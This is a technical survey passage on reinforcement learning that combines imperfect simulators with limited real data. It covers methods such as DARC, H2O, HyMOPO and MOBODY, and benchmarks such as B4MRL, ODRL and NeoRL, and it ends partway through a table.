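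## Combining real data with an imperfect simulator

A hospital that cannot run new trials can still compare its simulator with its existing records. Some methods that combine the two leave the simulator unchanged and give less weight to simulated steps that the real system would rarely produce. Others learn a correction from the records and add it to the simulator's predictions. Some newer methods train on two fixed datasets, a large one from a mismatched system such as a simulator and a small one from the real system.

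All of these methods try to deal with the *dynamics gap*, the difference between the next-state probabilities in the simulator and those in the real environment. They generally assume the rewards are the same in both.

### Estimating the gap with two classifiers

To reweight a simulated step, the learner needs the ratio

$$w(s,a,s') = \frac{P_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)}$$

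It has no formula for the real probabilities, but it has examples from both systems and can train classifiers to tell them apart. One classifier sees the whole step and estimates the probability $p(\text{real} \mid s,a,s')$ that it came from the real records. The other sees only the state and action and estimates $p(\text{real} \mid s,a)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{p(\text{real} \mid s,a,s')\; p(s' \mid s,a)}{p(\text{real} \mid s,a)}$$

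where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the frequency of $s'$ in the pooled data. The same equation holds for the simulator with "sim" in place of "real". Dividing one by the other cancels the pooled frequency:

$$w(s,a,s') = \frac{p(\text{real} \mid s,a,s')}{1-p(\text{real} \mid s,a,s')} \bigg/ \frac{p(\text{real} \mid s,a)}{1-p(\text{real} \mid s,a)}$$

Suppose a robot takes a corner fast 1,000 times in reality and 1,000 times in the simulator. It stays upright in 200 of the real attempts and 800 of the simulated ones. Of the 1,000 attempts that end upright, 200 are real, so the classifier whose input includes the outcome gives a 0.2 probability that such an attempt is real. The other classifier gives 0.5, because half of all the attempts are real. The ratio is $(0.2/0.8)/(0.5/0.5) = 0.25$, which is correct, since the real robot stays upright a quarter as often as the simulated one. For falls, the ratio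 is 4.

The classifier that ignores the outcome is needed because simulated data are usually far more plentiful than real data. With 4,000 simulated attempts instead of 1,000, the probabilities drop to 0.059 and 0.2, but the ratio of the odds is still 0.25.

DARC, a method from *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), adds the logarithm of this estimate, $\log w$, to the reward for each simulated step. This term is −1.39 if the robot stays upright and +1.39 if it falls. Its average over the simulator's outcomes is −0.83, so the agent loses reward on average for choosing an action that the simulator gets wrong. DARC uses the real data only to train the classifiers.

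### H2O: learning from both sources at once

In 2022, Niu, Sharma and colleagues, in *When to Trust Your Simulator*, introduced H2O, which learns values from the real records and from new practice in the simulator at the same time. Its critic minimizes

$$\beta\Big[\log\sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)\,e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{D}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q-\text{target})^2\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{B}\big[w\,(Q-\text{target})^2\big]$$

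where $D$ is the real dataset and $B$ holds the simulated steps. The last term uses the ratio to correct the Bellman error. If staying upright is worth 10 and falling is worth 0, the simulator's outcomes give fast cornering a value of $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. With the weights, the estimate becomes $0.8 \times 0.25 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 \times 0 = 2$, the true value.

The bracket is a version of the penalty in conservative Q-learning (CQL). H2O adds the weight $\omega(s,a)$, which is each state-action pair's share of the total dynamics gap. H2O measures the gap as the average of $\log(1/w)$ over the simulator's outcomes. This average is 0.83 for fast cornering and zero wherever the simulator is right, so the penalty falls mainly on actions that the simulator gets wrong.

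Niu and colleagues show that, for values stored in a table and with a simplified penalty, each update lowers the value by

$$\beta\,\frac{\omega(s,a) - d_D(s,a)}{d_D(s,a) + d_B(s,a)}$$

where $d_D$ and $d_B$ are the shares of the real and simulated data that show action $a$ in state $s$. An action with 25% of the gap, 5% of the real data and 15% of the simulated data loses $\beta$. An action with 10% of the gap, 30% of the real data and 10% of the simulated data gains $0.5\beta$. H2O therefore overestimates some well-documented actions, which Niu and colleagues defend as a way to encourage exploration where the data are good.

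The H2O experiments used HalfCheetah, with the ordinary version as the real environment. Each faulty simulator had one error: doubled gravity, friction reduced to 0.3 of normal, or random noise added to every torque. The table gives returns averaged over these three simulators. DARC+ is a variant of DARC that also trains its critic and policy on the real records, without H2O's corrections.

| Real dataset | SAC, simulator only | CQL, data only | DARC | DARC+ | H2O |
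|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 3,778 | 6,066 | 5,536 | 5,689 | 7,048 |
| medium-replay | 3,778 | 5,774 | 5,248 | 5,159 | 6,496 |
| medium-expert | 3,778 | 3,748 | 6,362 | 2,931 | 5,577 |

H2O was best in all six combinations with the medium and medium-replay data. DARC was best in all three with the medium-expert data, although two of those were nearly ties. CQL is a weak baseline on the medium-expert data. In tests by Linial and colleagues, implicit Q-learning (IQL) scored 94.3 on that dataset, which corresponds to a return of about 11,400. A user with that data would have done far better using IQL without the simulator.

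Most of H2O's benefit seems to come from the ratio in the Bellman error. With doubled gravity and medium-replay data, the full method had a return of 6,813. Spreading the penalty evenly instead of using $\omega$ lowered it only to 6,675, a difference well within the variation between runs. Removing the ratio lowered it to 4,721, which is worse than CQL without a simulator.

Niu and colleagues also tested H2O on a real robot that balances on two wheels. They recorded 100,000 steps under human control and built a simulator that did not model sliding friction realistically and left out the motors' dead zones, the range of small commands to which a motor does not respond. When told to stand still, the robot was steady after 11 seconds with H2O, but with CQL it hit the ground at 12 seconds. With SAC, DARC and DARC+, it fell almost immediately. When told to move at 0.2 metres per second, it kept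 close to that speed with H2O and went almost twice as fast with CQL. Niu and colleagues plotted runs but did not report success rates, so the results show that H2O can work on a real robot but not how reliably.

### What H2O+ changed

A year later, *H2O+* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) listed four drawbacks of H2O. The CQL penalty was too conservative, so the agent first had to unlearn values that were too low. The penalty also could not easily be replaced with a newer offline method. H2O had no mechanism for exploring the simulator, and its measure of the gap took a lot of computation and was prone to error. Calculating $\omega$ requires many possible next states for the same state and action. A simulator may not be able to generate these on demand, so H2O averages over random points near the one next state it has.

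H2O+ drops the penalty and $\omega$ but keeps the ratio. It learns a state value $V$ from the real records alone, in the same way as IQL, and mixes it into the target for both real and simulated steps:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\Big[\lambda V(s') + (1-\lambda)\big(Q(s',a') - \beta\log\pi(a' \mid s')\big)\Big]$$

The last term is SAC's exploration bonus. Suppose $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, the next state's value from the records is 10, and the critic's estimate for the policy's next action is 14. Without this bonus, the target is 13.6 with $\lambda = 0$, 13.24 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 11.8 with $\lambda = 0.5$.

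Niu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$, so the real records' value has only a mild effect. Their tests suggest this part of the design matters little. With doubled gravity and medium-replay data, the return was 6,861 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 6,738 with $\lambda = 0$. Removing the ratio while keeping $\lambda = 0.1$ lowered the return to 5,579.

On HalfCheetah with medium data, H2O+ had an average return of 7,187 across nine kinds of simulator error, compared with 6,896 for the older H2O. On Walker2D with medium-replay data, IQL, which used no simulator, averaged 3,390. Across seven kinds of simulator error, H2O+ averaged 3,596 and H2O averaged 2,738. Adding a simulator therefore raised the return by 6% with H2O+ but lowered it by 19% with H2O.

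The robot test for H2O+ took place on a furry carpet and used only 16,588 recorded steps for both tasks, or about 90 seconds of human control. Only H2O+ and IQL kept the robot standing for more than 30 seconds. H2O+ kept it within 0.2 metres of its starting point, while with IQL it swung as far as 1.6 metres. H2O, which had balanced the robot in the earlier study with 100,000 steps, kept it up for no more than 3 seconds. The smaller dataset may explain this, but the floor was also different.

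### HyMOPO: adding a learned correction

Reweighting changes how much each simulated outcome counts, but not the outcome itself. HyMOPO, which Linial and colleagues built by adding a simulator to MOPO, instead moves each predicted outcome closer to the recorded one.

It begins by running every recorded observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$ through the simulator, which gives a predicted next observation $o'_{i,\text{sim}}$. It then trains a function $f$ to fill in the difference from the recorded next observation $o'_i$:

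$$\min_f\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big\| o'_i - \big(o'_{i,\text{sim}} + f(o_i,a_i)\big)\big\|$$

Suppose a simulated cart moves 1.0 metre after a push of strength 1 and 2.0 metres after a push of strength 2, while the real cart moves 0.8 and 1.6 metres. The correction is −0.2 metres for the weaker push and −0.4 metres for the stronger one. For a push of strength 1.5, the simulator predicts 1.5 metres, and a correction learned from these two examples lowers this to about 1.2 metres.

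HyMOPO trains several copies of $f$ from different starting weights. Each copy predicts an average correction, the uncertainty around it, and the reward. To generate practice data, the algorithm starts from a recorded observation, and the policy chooses an action. The simulator predicts the next observation, and a randomly chosen copy adds its correction. This repeats for a fixed number of steps. Each reward is reduced by $\lambda$ times the largest uncertainty that any copy predicts. SAC then updates the policy on a mix of real and generated steps.

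In their HalfCheetah experiments, Linial and colleagues used sequences of five steps and set $\lambda$ to zero, which turned off the algorithm's uncertainty penalty. Their results therefore do not show how well the penalty works. Without it, HyMOPO scored 72.9 with doubled gravity and medium data, compared with 51.0 for H2O.

A correction is often easier to learn than the whole system, because the simulator already accounts for most of the motion. Linial and colleagues note that if the simulator is completely wrong, learning the correction is typically as hard as learning the dynamics from the records alone. The method also requires a simulator that can start from any recorded observation. This is easy for HalfCheetah but hard for a patient simulator that depends on variables the hospital never measured.

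When several simulators are available, engineers can combine them in a similar way, which is called *multi-fidelity* learning. A fast, crude simulator might predict that the cart moves 1.0 metre and a slow, detailed one 0.85, when it actually moves 0.8. A model can learn the correction from 1.0 to 0.85 using as many runs of the detailed simulator as is practical. The scarce real data are then needed only for the remaining correction, from 0.85 to 0.8.

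### Swift: corrections from real flights

The best-known success of learned corrections is Swift, an autonomous racing drone. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained Swift's policy in simulation with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The drone relied only on its onboard camera and motion sensors. At racing speed, its position estimates drifted, and it did not accelerate exactly as the simulator predicted.

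Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone around the real track while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. They used data from these flights to model the errors in the position estimates with Gaussian processes, which fit smooth random functions to data. They modelled the errors in acceleration with nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the most similar recorded examples. They then added both models to the simulator and continued training there.

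Swift then raced against three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. It also set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human. In eight of its ten losses, it collided with a gate or the opponent. It also depended on the surroundings looking much as they had during training.

Swift's developers could collect the data they needed. The recorded flights followed the same track as the races, so the corrections covered most of the situations the final policy would encounter. The developers also had accurate external measurements of the drone's position, and the data did not depend on a human pilot's decisions made for unrecorded reasons. A hospital would rarely have any of these advantages.

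### A large wrong dataset and a small right one

In *off-dynamics offline reinforcement learning*, the learner has a large source dataset from one system and a small target dataset from the system where it will be used, but it cannot practise in either system. In the experiments below, the source dataset has 1 million steps and the target dataset has 5,000. In HalfCheetah, 5,000 steps take just over four minutes, but the cooling system that makes a decision every five minutes would take 17 days.

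Pooling the two datasets does not work well because target steps make up only 0.5% of the total, so a model trained on the pooled data mostly describes the source. Penalizing mismatched source steps relies on a ratio from two classifiers, which becomes extreme or undefined if the source and target rarely produce the same outcomes. *MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that DARA, an offline version of DARC, did no better overall than IQL on the pooled data. Penalties and filters also keep the policy close to situations where the source and target agree, but the highest rewards may lie elsewhere.

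MOBODY instead learns a model of the target system, with help from the source. It relies on the observation that the two systems often need different actions to reach the same next state. If the real floor has twice the friction, for example, a cart may need a push of 2 to move as far as a push of 1 moves it in the simulator. MOBODY therefore trains a separate action encoder $\psi$ for each system, which translates the action into a common internal form, and shares the rest of the model:

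$$s' = \phi_T\big(z_s + \psi(z_s, a)\big), \qquad z_s = \phi_E(s)$$

Here $\phi_E$ encodes the state and $\phi_T$ predicts the next state. In the example, both action encoders should map their pushes to the same effective push. The shared part learns from the million source steps how an effective push moves the cart, so the 5,000 target steps are needed mainly to train the target encoder to halve the push.

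Training reduces both the error in the predicted next state and the distance between $z_s + \psi(z_s,a)$ and the encoding of the actual next state. Another term, the *cycle transition loss*, trains $\phi_T$ to return the original state when the action's contribution is removed. The policy is then trained in the learned target model, with a MOPO-style penalty for uncertainty, and on the target and source data, with the source rewards adjusted as in DARA.

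To keep the policy near recorded actions, Guo and colleagues use the imitation penalty from TD3-BC, but multiply it by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,\pi(s))}{\text{average } |Q|}\right)$$

They describe this as favouring actions with high value in the target system. But as written, the weight depends on the policy's own action rather than the recorded one, so it strengthens imitation in states where the policy is expected to do well.

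MOBODY averaged 44.6 and the next best method 30.8 across 32 tests on four simulated robots, in which the target's gravity or friction was between 0.1 and 5 times the source's. MOBODY's largest gains came with large shifts. On Walker2D with five times normal gravity, it scored 46 and every other method about 5, although its standard deviation was 21 over three runs. With the same shift on Hopper, every method failed, scoring below 10.

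Across the eight Walker2D tests, MOBODY averaged 50.8. Training its model on the 5,000 target steps alone lowered the average to 34.0, so the source data clearly helped. Removing the cycle loss had about the same effect (33.5), and so did replacing the weighted imitation penalty with the ordinary one (32.8). Compared with a model trained on the pooled data, MOBODY's learned model had much lower error in one of four comparisons, slightly lower error in two and slightly higher error in the other.

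### Keeping the parts of the source that fit

A simulator may be accurate in some situations and wrong in others. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) proposes LoDADA, which evaluates each region separately. It groups target steps with similar next states into 30 or 50 clusters, then assigns each source step to the nearest cluster and discards source steps that are far from every cluster.

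Within each cluster, a classifier sees a state and action and estimates the probability $D$ that they came from the target. If $A$ is the target's share of the cluster, the mismatch of a source step is

$$d = \log\frac{A\,(1-D)}{(1-A)\,D}$$

In a cluster with 100 target and 900 source steps, $A$ is 0.1. A source step with $D = 0.1$ has a mismatch of zero, because the classifier cannot distinguish it from a target step. With $D = 0.02$, the mismatch is 1.69. LoDADA keeps 90% of the source steps in the group of clusters with the lowest average mismatch, 80% in the middle group and 70% in the highest group. IQL then learns from the remaining steps, giving more weight to source steps with a low mismatch, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the actions in the target data.

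LoDADA averaged 37.7 on the gravity and friction tests, compared with 32.7 for the next best method and 28.0 for IQL on the pooled data. Its total lead over the next best method was 15.5%. In another experiment, Xia and colleagues left the target unchanged and added different amounts of noise to different regions of the source data. LoDADA's lead grew to 29.3% in this experiment, which supports the idea of judging each region separately.

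A cluster in LoDADA can look mismatched even when the physics is identical, if the people or policies that produced the two datasets behaved differently. H2O uses its second classifier to cancel differences in how often each source contains a state and action, but LoDADA has no such step. In the main experiments, policies of similar skill generated both datasets, so this problem would have been mild.

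Xia and colleagues did not compare LoDADA with MOBODY, which had a higher average score on the same set of shifts. With five times normal gravity on Walker2D, LoDADA scored 8.6 and MOBODY 46. LoDADA's low score makes sense, because a filter can only select source steps that fit the target, and few will fit after such a large change. LoDADA's results stayed fairly stable when Xia and colleagues removed up to half of the target data. They became noticeably worse with only 500 to 1,000 target steps, or when a poor policy had collected the target data.

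In both studies, the target system was another simulator with a known change, and Xia and colleagues leave real-world tests to future work. The results show that 5,000 steps can be enough to adapt to a different gravity setting, but a real system may differ from its simulator in many ways at once.

### When biased data provably help

In *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study when data from a system that differs from the real one are worth using. Their learner has $N$ recorded episodes from this source system and can practise for $K$ episodes in the real one. It is also given an upper bound $\nu(s,a)$ on how much the two systems' transition probabilities differ, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all next states.

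The algorithm calculates two upper limits on the value of each action and uses the lower one. Suppose the real data give an estimate of 6 with a margin of 3, for an upper limit of 9. The pooled data give an estimate of 6.5 with a margin of 0.5 for sampling error and 1 for bias, for an upper limit of 8, so the algorithm uses 8. If the allowance for bias were 4, the pooled limit would be 11 and the algorithm would use 9, which does not depend on the source data.

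After practice, the value of the learned policy falls short of the best by at most about

$$H \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{SA}{K}},\;\; H\nu_{\max} + \sqrt{\frac{S}{N/C + K/A}}\right\}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\nu_{\max}$ is the largest $\nu(s,a)$. The constant $C$ measures coverage. It is the highest ratio between how often the best policy would take an action in a state of the real system and how often the source data show it.

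The left-hand expression uses only real practice, and the right-hand one adds the source data. The table shows both for 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode, a million source episodes and $C = 10$. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so a policy's value is at most 10. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the pattern in the table is meaningful, not the exact values.

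| Real episodes | Real data only | With source data, $\nu_{\max} = 0.005$ | With source data, $\nu_{\max} = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

Biased data help when real experience is scarce and the bias is small. After a million real episodes, even the slightly biased data no longer help. More source data would not change this, because they reduce the sampling error but not the term $H\nu_{\max}$. If the source data never include an action that the best policy takes, $C$ is infinite and $N/C$ is zero, so the source data do not help, no matter how much there is.

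Wu and colleagues also prove a more detailed result for individual actions. Source data reduce the real practice needed only for actions that are worse than the best one by more than the allowance for bias. An old dataset can therefore help rule out clearly bad actions, but it can't show which of two nearly equal actions is better.

Setting the limit $\nu$ requires some prior knowledge of the bias. Wu and colleagues cite a proof by Cheung and Lyu (2024) that, without such knowledge, no hybrid algorithm for one-step problems can guarantee better results than real practice alone. They argue that the same must hold for longer problems, which include one-step problems as a special case. They also provide a version of their algorithm for an unknown bias, but it cannot guarantee better results than real practice alone either.

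H2O and HyMOPO have a harder task than the learner in this theory because they cannot collect new real data and must estimate the bias from the same fixed records they use for everything else.

### When the real data are the problem

Neither reweighting nor correction can repair the simulator in situations that the records don't cover. Suppose a push of strength 5 makes the real cart's wheels slip, so the cart moves only 3 metres. The simulator predicts 5 metres, and a correction learned from weak pushes would reduce this to 4. Every copy of the correction learned from the same weak pushes, so they might all predict 4 metres, and the uncertainty penalty would then be small.

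Reweighting fails in a different way if the real data has no examples of fast cornering, because the classifiers can then only guess the ratio. Even a correct ratio doesn't help if the simulator never produces an important outcome, such as a fall. Suppose the simulated robot always stays upright and the real one stays upright 20% of the time. The correct ratio for staying upright is 0.2, but the only target in the data is still 10. The weight slows the critic's learning, but the critic still learns 10 instead of 2. Only a penalty, such as H2O's, could then lower the estimate.

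Hidden confounding is worse, because adjusting a correct simulator to match confounded records can make it wrong. In the earlier example with two treatments, the true success rates were 5/12 for the strong treatment and 5/18 for the mild one, but the confounded records showed 1/4 and 1/3. A perfect simulator would predict the true rates, so its predictions would not match the hospital's records.

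The two classifiers would compare the simulator with the records and give successes with the strong treatment a ratio of $(1/4)/(5/12) = 0.6$, so reweighting would turn the correct rate of 5/12 back into the records' 1/4. For the mild treatment, the ratio is 1.2, which turns 5/18 into 1/3. A learned correction would produce the same rates by subtracting 1/6 from the strong treatment's rate and adding 1/18 to the mild one's. Either method would recommend the worse treatment, although the simulator alone would have recommended the better one.

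MOBODY and LoDADA would have the same error if their small target dataset were confounded, because they also use it as ground truth. Confounding also hurt performance in experiments. When Linial and colleagues removed one important velocity reading from the records, HyMOPO's score fell from 72.9 to 35.2, about the same as SAC's score in the faulty simulator without any records.

A disagreement between the simulator and the records does not show which of them is wrong. Where well-tested physics supports the simulator, a large disagreement may be a sign of confounding in the records rather than a simulator error to correct. A small target dataset may be feasible to collect through randomization, because a hospital or factory may be able to randomize a few thousand decisions among options it considers safe, even if it could never randomize a million. These decisions would be free of confounding,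 and a method such as MOBODY could use them to adapt the much larger source dataset.

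## Benchmarks for biased data and wrong simulators

When a policy fails in a real plant or hospital, it is hard to tell whether the cause was actions missing from the data, an unrecorded reason for the actions taken, a wrong simulator, or a combination of these. Benchmarks separate the causes by adding a known error to a simulated system and measuring how much each method's performance drops.

Linial and colleagues built B4MRL ("Benchmarks for Mechanistic Offline Reinforcement Learning") to test hybrid methods, which learn from both a dataset and a simulator. An unmodified simulated robot stands in for the real world. The learner gets a D4RL dataset recorded from that robot and a faulty copy of the simulator to practise in. In some tests, the data are faulty too.

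### How B4MRL creates each error

The benchmark has four challenges: wrong dynamics, partial observability, action discrepancy and hidden confounding. Most come in a mild and a strong version. The table lists the simulator errors for HalfCheetah. The number in brackets is the score of a soft actor-critic (SAC) policy trained only in the simulator with that error.

| Error in the simulator | Mild version | Strong version |
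|---|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics | friction × 0.3 (65.9) | gravity 19.6 instead of 9.81 (35.1) |
| Noise added to every reading | standard deviation 0.01 (80.0) | standard deviation 0.05 (45.7) |
| One reading missing | angular velocity of the front foot (83.3) | vertical velocity of the front tip (64.0) |
| Noise added to every action | standard deviation 0.2 (82.4) | standard deviation 0.5 (62.7) |

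Linial and colleagues trained SAC without each of the 17 readings in turn, then chose which ones would be missing. They set a missing reading to zero instead of deleting it so that the simulator and the dataset have the same number of columns.

The tests for hidden confounding apply the same noise levels and missing readings to the dataset after a policy with accurate readings has produced it. In these tests, the hybrid methods must also use the simulator with doubled gravity.

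B4MRL's action challenge is narrower than the problem that motivates it, because the benchmark adds noise to the same six torques rather than giving the simulator a different set of actions.

The experiments compare seven algorithms. SAC and TD3 use only the simulator, while TD3-BC, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and MOPO use only the data. H2O and HyMOPO use both. Each algorithm ran three times with different random seeds.

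B4MRL also defines errors for the Hopper and Walker2D robots and for a highway driving task. In the highway task, the simulated road has 15 cars and the test road has 3, so a policy can learn to drive too cautiously. Linial and colleagues report only SAC's scores for these tasks, so they compare all seven methods on only one robot. On Hopper, the standard deviation of SAC's scores was as high as 35 points.

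### When a second source made things worse

The table shows some of the HalfCheetah results. The first five rows use accurate data and a faulty simulator. In the last row, the data lack the vertical velocity and the simulator has doubled gravity.

| Error | Data | SAC | TD3-BC | IQL | MOPO | H2O | HyMOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled gravity | medium | 35.1 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 66.1 | 51.0 | 72.9 |
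| Doubled gravity | medium-expert | 35.1 | 84.3 | 94.3 | 49.2 | 41.2 | 95.1 |
| Low friction | random | 65.9 | 12.2 | 14.7 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 40.0 |
| Strong noise in readings | medium-expert | 45.7 | 84.3 | 94.3 | 49.2 | 33.9 | 56.2 |
| Strong noise in actions | medium | 62.7 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 66.1 | 60.3 | 54.3 |
| Velocity missing from data | medium-expert | 35.1 | 74.3 | 64.0 | 2.9 | 18.7 | 27.0 |

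HyMOPO did well when the simulator's error was systematic. Its correction is a function of the observation and action, so it can learn, for example, that the simulated robot always falls too fast. With doubled gravity and medium data, it beat every method that used a single source.

Random noise is different, because no function of the observation and action can predict it. With strong noise in the simulator's readings or actions, and medium or medium-replay data, HyMOPO scored 10 to 20 points below MOPO, which is much the same algorithm without a simulator. With medium-expert data and noisy readings, IQL and TD3-BC, which don't use a simulator, did far better than the methods that do. In that setting, H2O did worse than SAC trained only in the faulty simulator.

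Adding poor data to simulator training can also make results worse, even when the simulator is useful. With low friction, SAC scored 65.9 without any recorded data, while HyMOPO and H2O, which also used the random dataset, scored 40.0 and 30.4. A likely reason for HyMOPO's lower score is that it starts each practice run from a recorded observation and continues for only five steps, so the policy seldom practises fast running if the records contain none.

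Linial and colleagues argue that a hybrid method should do at least as well as the better of its two sources. Their full tables cover 48 combinations of error and dataset. HyMOPO beat all five single-source methods in 15 of them, and H2O did so in one.

| Error | Combinations | HyMOPO best | H2O best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Noisy or missing readings in the simulator | 16 | 2 | 0 |
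| Noisy actions in the simulator | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy or missing readings in the data, with doubled gravity | 16 | 8 | 0 |

This is a strict standard, because a user would not know in advance which single-source method was best. Some of the margins are also under a point, which is too small a difference to establish with three runs. Still, the count is less favourable to HyMOPO than the paper's text, in which it beats the other methods in most tests with noisy or missing simulator readings. The text also places HyMOPO below MOPO when the simulator lacks the foot's angular velocity and the data are medium, but in the table HyMOPO scores 76.1 and MOPO 66.1.

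### How much of the loss is confounding?

The largest losses came from flawed data. When vertical velocity was missing from the medium-expert records, HyMOPO fell from 95.1 to 27.0, while TD3-BC fell only from 84.3 to 74.3. When it was missing from the simulator instead, HyMOPO still scored 79.9, although that simulator had normal gravity. Linial and colleagues conclude that hidden confounding is a serious problem for hybrid methods.

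But deleting a reading from the records causes partial observability as well as confounding, and the partial observability would do harm even if the recorded policy had never used the reading.

Some of the paper's other datasets help separate the two. Linial and colleagues trained new agents without the vertical velocity, picked a version that scored about 40, and recorded its behaviour. These records also lack the vertical velocity, but the agent's choices could not have depended on it. One of the new agents chose each action from its last three observations. All the hybrid methods in this table used the simulator with doubled gravity.

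| Data | MOPO | TD3-BC | IQL | H2O | HyMOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, complete | 66.1 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 72.9 |
| Medium, velocity deleted after recording | 29.4 | 46.1 | 46.5 | 34.5 | 35.2 |
| Agent never had the velocity | 0.7 | 50.4 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.1 |
| Agent never had it, but used three observations | 3.0 | 49.8 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 32.0 |

HyMOPO scored 35.2 with confounding and 37.1 without it, so the missing reading alone could explain almost all of its fall from 72.9. MOPO and H2O did worse without confounding than with it. The comparison is rough because the datasets come from different policies, but it doesn't suggest that confounding was the main cause. Linial and colleagues call the three-observation data confounded in their text but list them as unconfounded in their table. The label makes little difference here because HyMOPO's score of 32.0 on those data is close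 to the other two.

HyMOPO's design suggests why the missing reading lowers performance so much. If the robot's front tip is falling at 1 metre per second, it should end up about 5 centimetres lower after one 0.05-second step. But HyMOPO starts the simulator from the recorded observation, in which the vertical velocity is zero, so the simulator predicts almost no drop. The correction can only add the average movement for all observations that look the same, some of which come from a robot on its way up. MOPO has a similar difficulty when it predicts the next observation. TD3-BC and IQL, which never predict observations, lost only about two points on the medium data.

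No such comparison exists for the medium-expert data, where the losses were largest. IQL lost 30 points there, and confounding may well account for part of that loss.

The tests with noisy data have a similar problem, because noise is a measurement error whether or not anyone acted on the true reading. Suppose a robot's height varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and stays the same from one step to the next. If the records contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a learner that predicts the next height from the current one will find a slope of

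$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+0.05^2} = 0.8$$

instead of 1. A robot 10 centimetres above its average height would appear to drop to 8 centimetres after one step and to about 3 after five. If the simulator had been right, a correction learned from these records would make it wrong. This would happen even if the recorded actions had come from coin tosses.

The random dataset provides a rough check, since an untrained policy's actions probably depend very little on the robot's state. Strong noise in those records still lowered IQL's score from 14.7 to 2.6 and MOPO's from 36.2 to 24.1.

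HyMOPO also ran without its uncertainty penalty, which might have kept the policy away from predictions that the flawed records support poorly. But MOPO presumably had a penalty, since Linial and colleagues used the settings from its original paper, and it still fell to 2.9 on the medium-expert data.

### ODRL: changing the robot's body and surroundings

B4MRL gives the learner at least 100,000 recorded steps from the real environment, and usually a million or more. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for learners with much less of this data. Its source and target systems differ only in their transition probabilities, as in the off-dynamics problems described earlier.

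For both the source and the target, the learner can either practise in the system or only use a fixed dataset from it, which gives four settings. H2O was designed for practice in the source with fixed data from the target, while MOBODY and LoDADA learn from fixed data in both. If the learner can practise in the target, it gets 100,000 steps there and a million in the source. The fixed target datasets have only 5,000 steps, or 10,000 for the maze tasks.

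There are 122 changes to the target system:

- Eighty involve four walking or running robots. Friction or gravity is 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times its source value, a joint has a smaller range, or a body part has a different size. For example, the hip joints of a four-legged robot can normally turn 30 degrees either way, but only 6 degrees in the hardest version.
- Eighteen put the four-legged robot in a maze with a new layout. It gets a reward only when it reaches the goal.
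- Twenty-four involve a robot hand that must twirl a pen, open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball. Some of its fingers are shorter than in the source, or the index finger and thumb bend less.

Lyu and colleagues tested a selection of these tasks, with five random seeds each. No method was best on every task. PAR, which penalizes source steps that don't fit a representation learned from the target, did best on the walking and running robots when it could interact with both systems. It failed on the hand, where it badly overestimated action values. DARC was among the few methods that did comparatively well there. In the mazes, no method achieved a meaningful score.

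A simple baseline, SAC trained on pooled steps from both systems with no correction for the gap between them, did surprisingly well on many tasks and sometimes beat methods designed to handle that gap. When the source was a fixed dataset, expert data often gave worse results in the target than data from weaker policies, perhaps because expert movements depend on exactly the physics that has changed.

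The size of a change also didn't reliably predict how difficult it was. For example, almost every method did well on a four-legged robot whose ankles had lost most of their range of motion. Nor did a policy's score in the source reliably predict its score in the target. VGDF, which keeps only the source steps whose estimated values fit the target, did well in the target despite poor scores in the source, while DARC often did well in the source but poorly in the target.

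Lyu and colleagues generally kept each method's settings the same across tasks, which they think explains some of the poor scores. Tuning for each task would probably have raised the scores, but a user with 5,000 real steps would have little data to tune with.

The later methods MOBODY and LoDADA did better than some of these baselines in the tests described earlier, but they still averaged less than half of an expert's score.

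Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests change one thing at a time and transfer a policy from one simulation to another.

### NeoRL: data from cautious controllers

Both B4MRL and ODRL use datasets from D4RL. Many of these datasets contain a lot of random exploration, unlike the logs of industrial controllers, which can also be short. A grid controller may act every five minutes, but a year of its log provides only 52 sequences if engineers divide it into weeks.

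Qin, Zhang and colleagues reproduced these conditions in the 52 tasks of *NeoRL*. The tasks cover three simulated robots, an industrial plant, trading in 30 stocks, energy storage in buildings, and discount coupons for online shoppers. For most tasks, the researchers trained SAC and kept versions that reached about 25, 50 and 75% of the expert's performance. These policies generated the data, acting without randomness at least 80% of the time. Each dataset contains 100, 1,000 or 10,000 sequences.

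Qin and colleagues compare each learned policy with the controller already in use, run without added randomness. Earlier benchmarks often used imitation as the baseline, which is easy to beat if the data contain a lot of exploration, because the imitator copies the bad exploratory actions too.

They also test whether a user could choose a good policy without trials. Each algorithm produces several policies with different settings. In one version of the comparison, they run all the policies in the test environment and keep the best settings. In the others, they choose by off-policy evaluation on a separate dataset, using either fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) or weighted importance sampling. The table gives average ranks among ten entries, where 1 is best.

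| Entry | Chosen by real trials | Chosen by FQE | Chosen by importance sampling |
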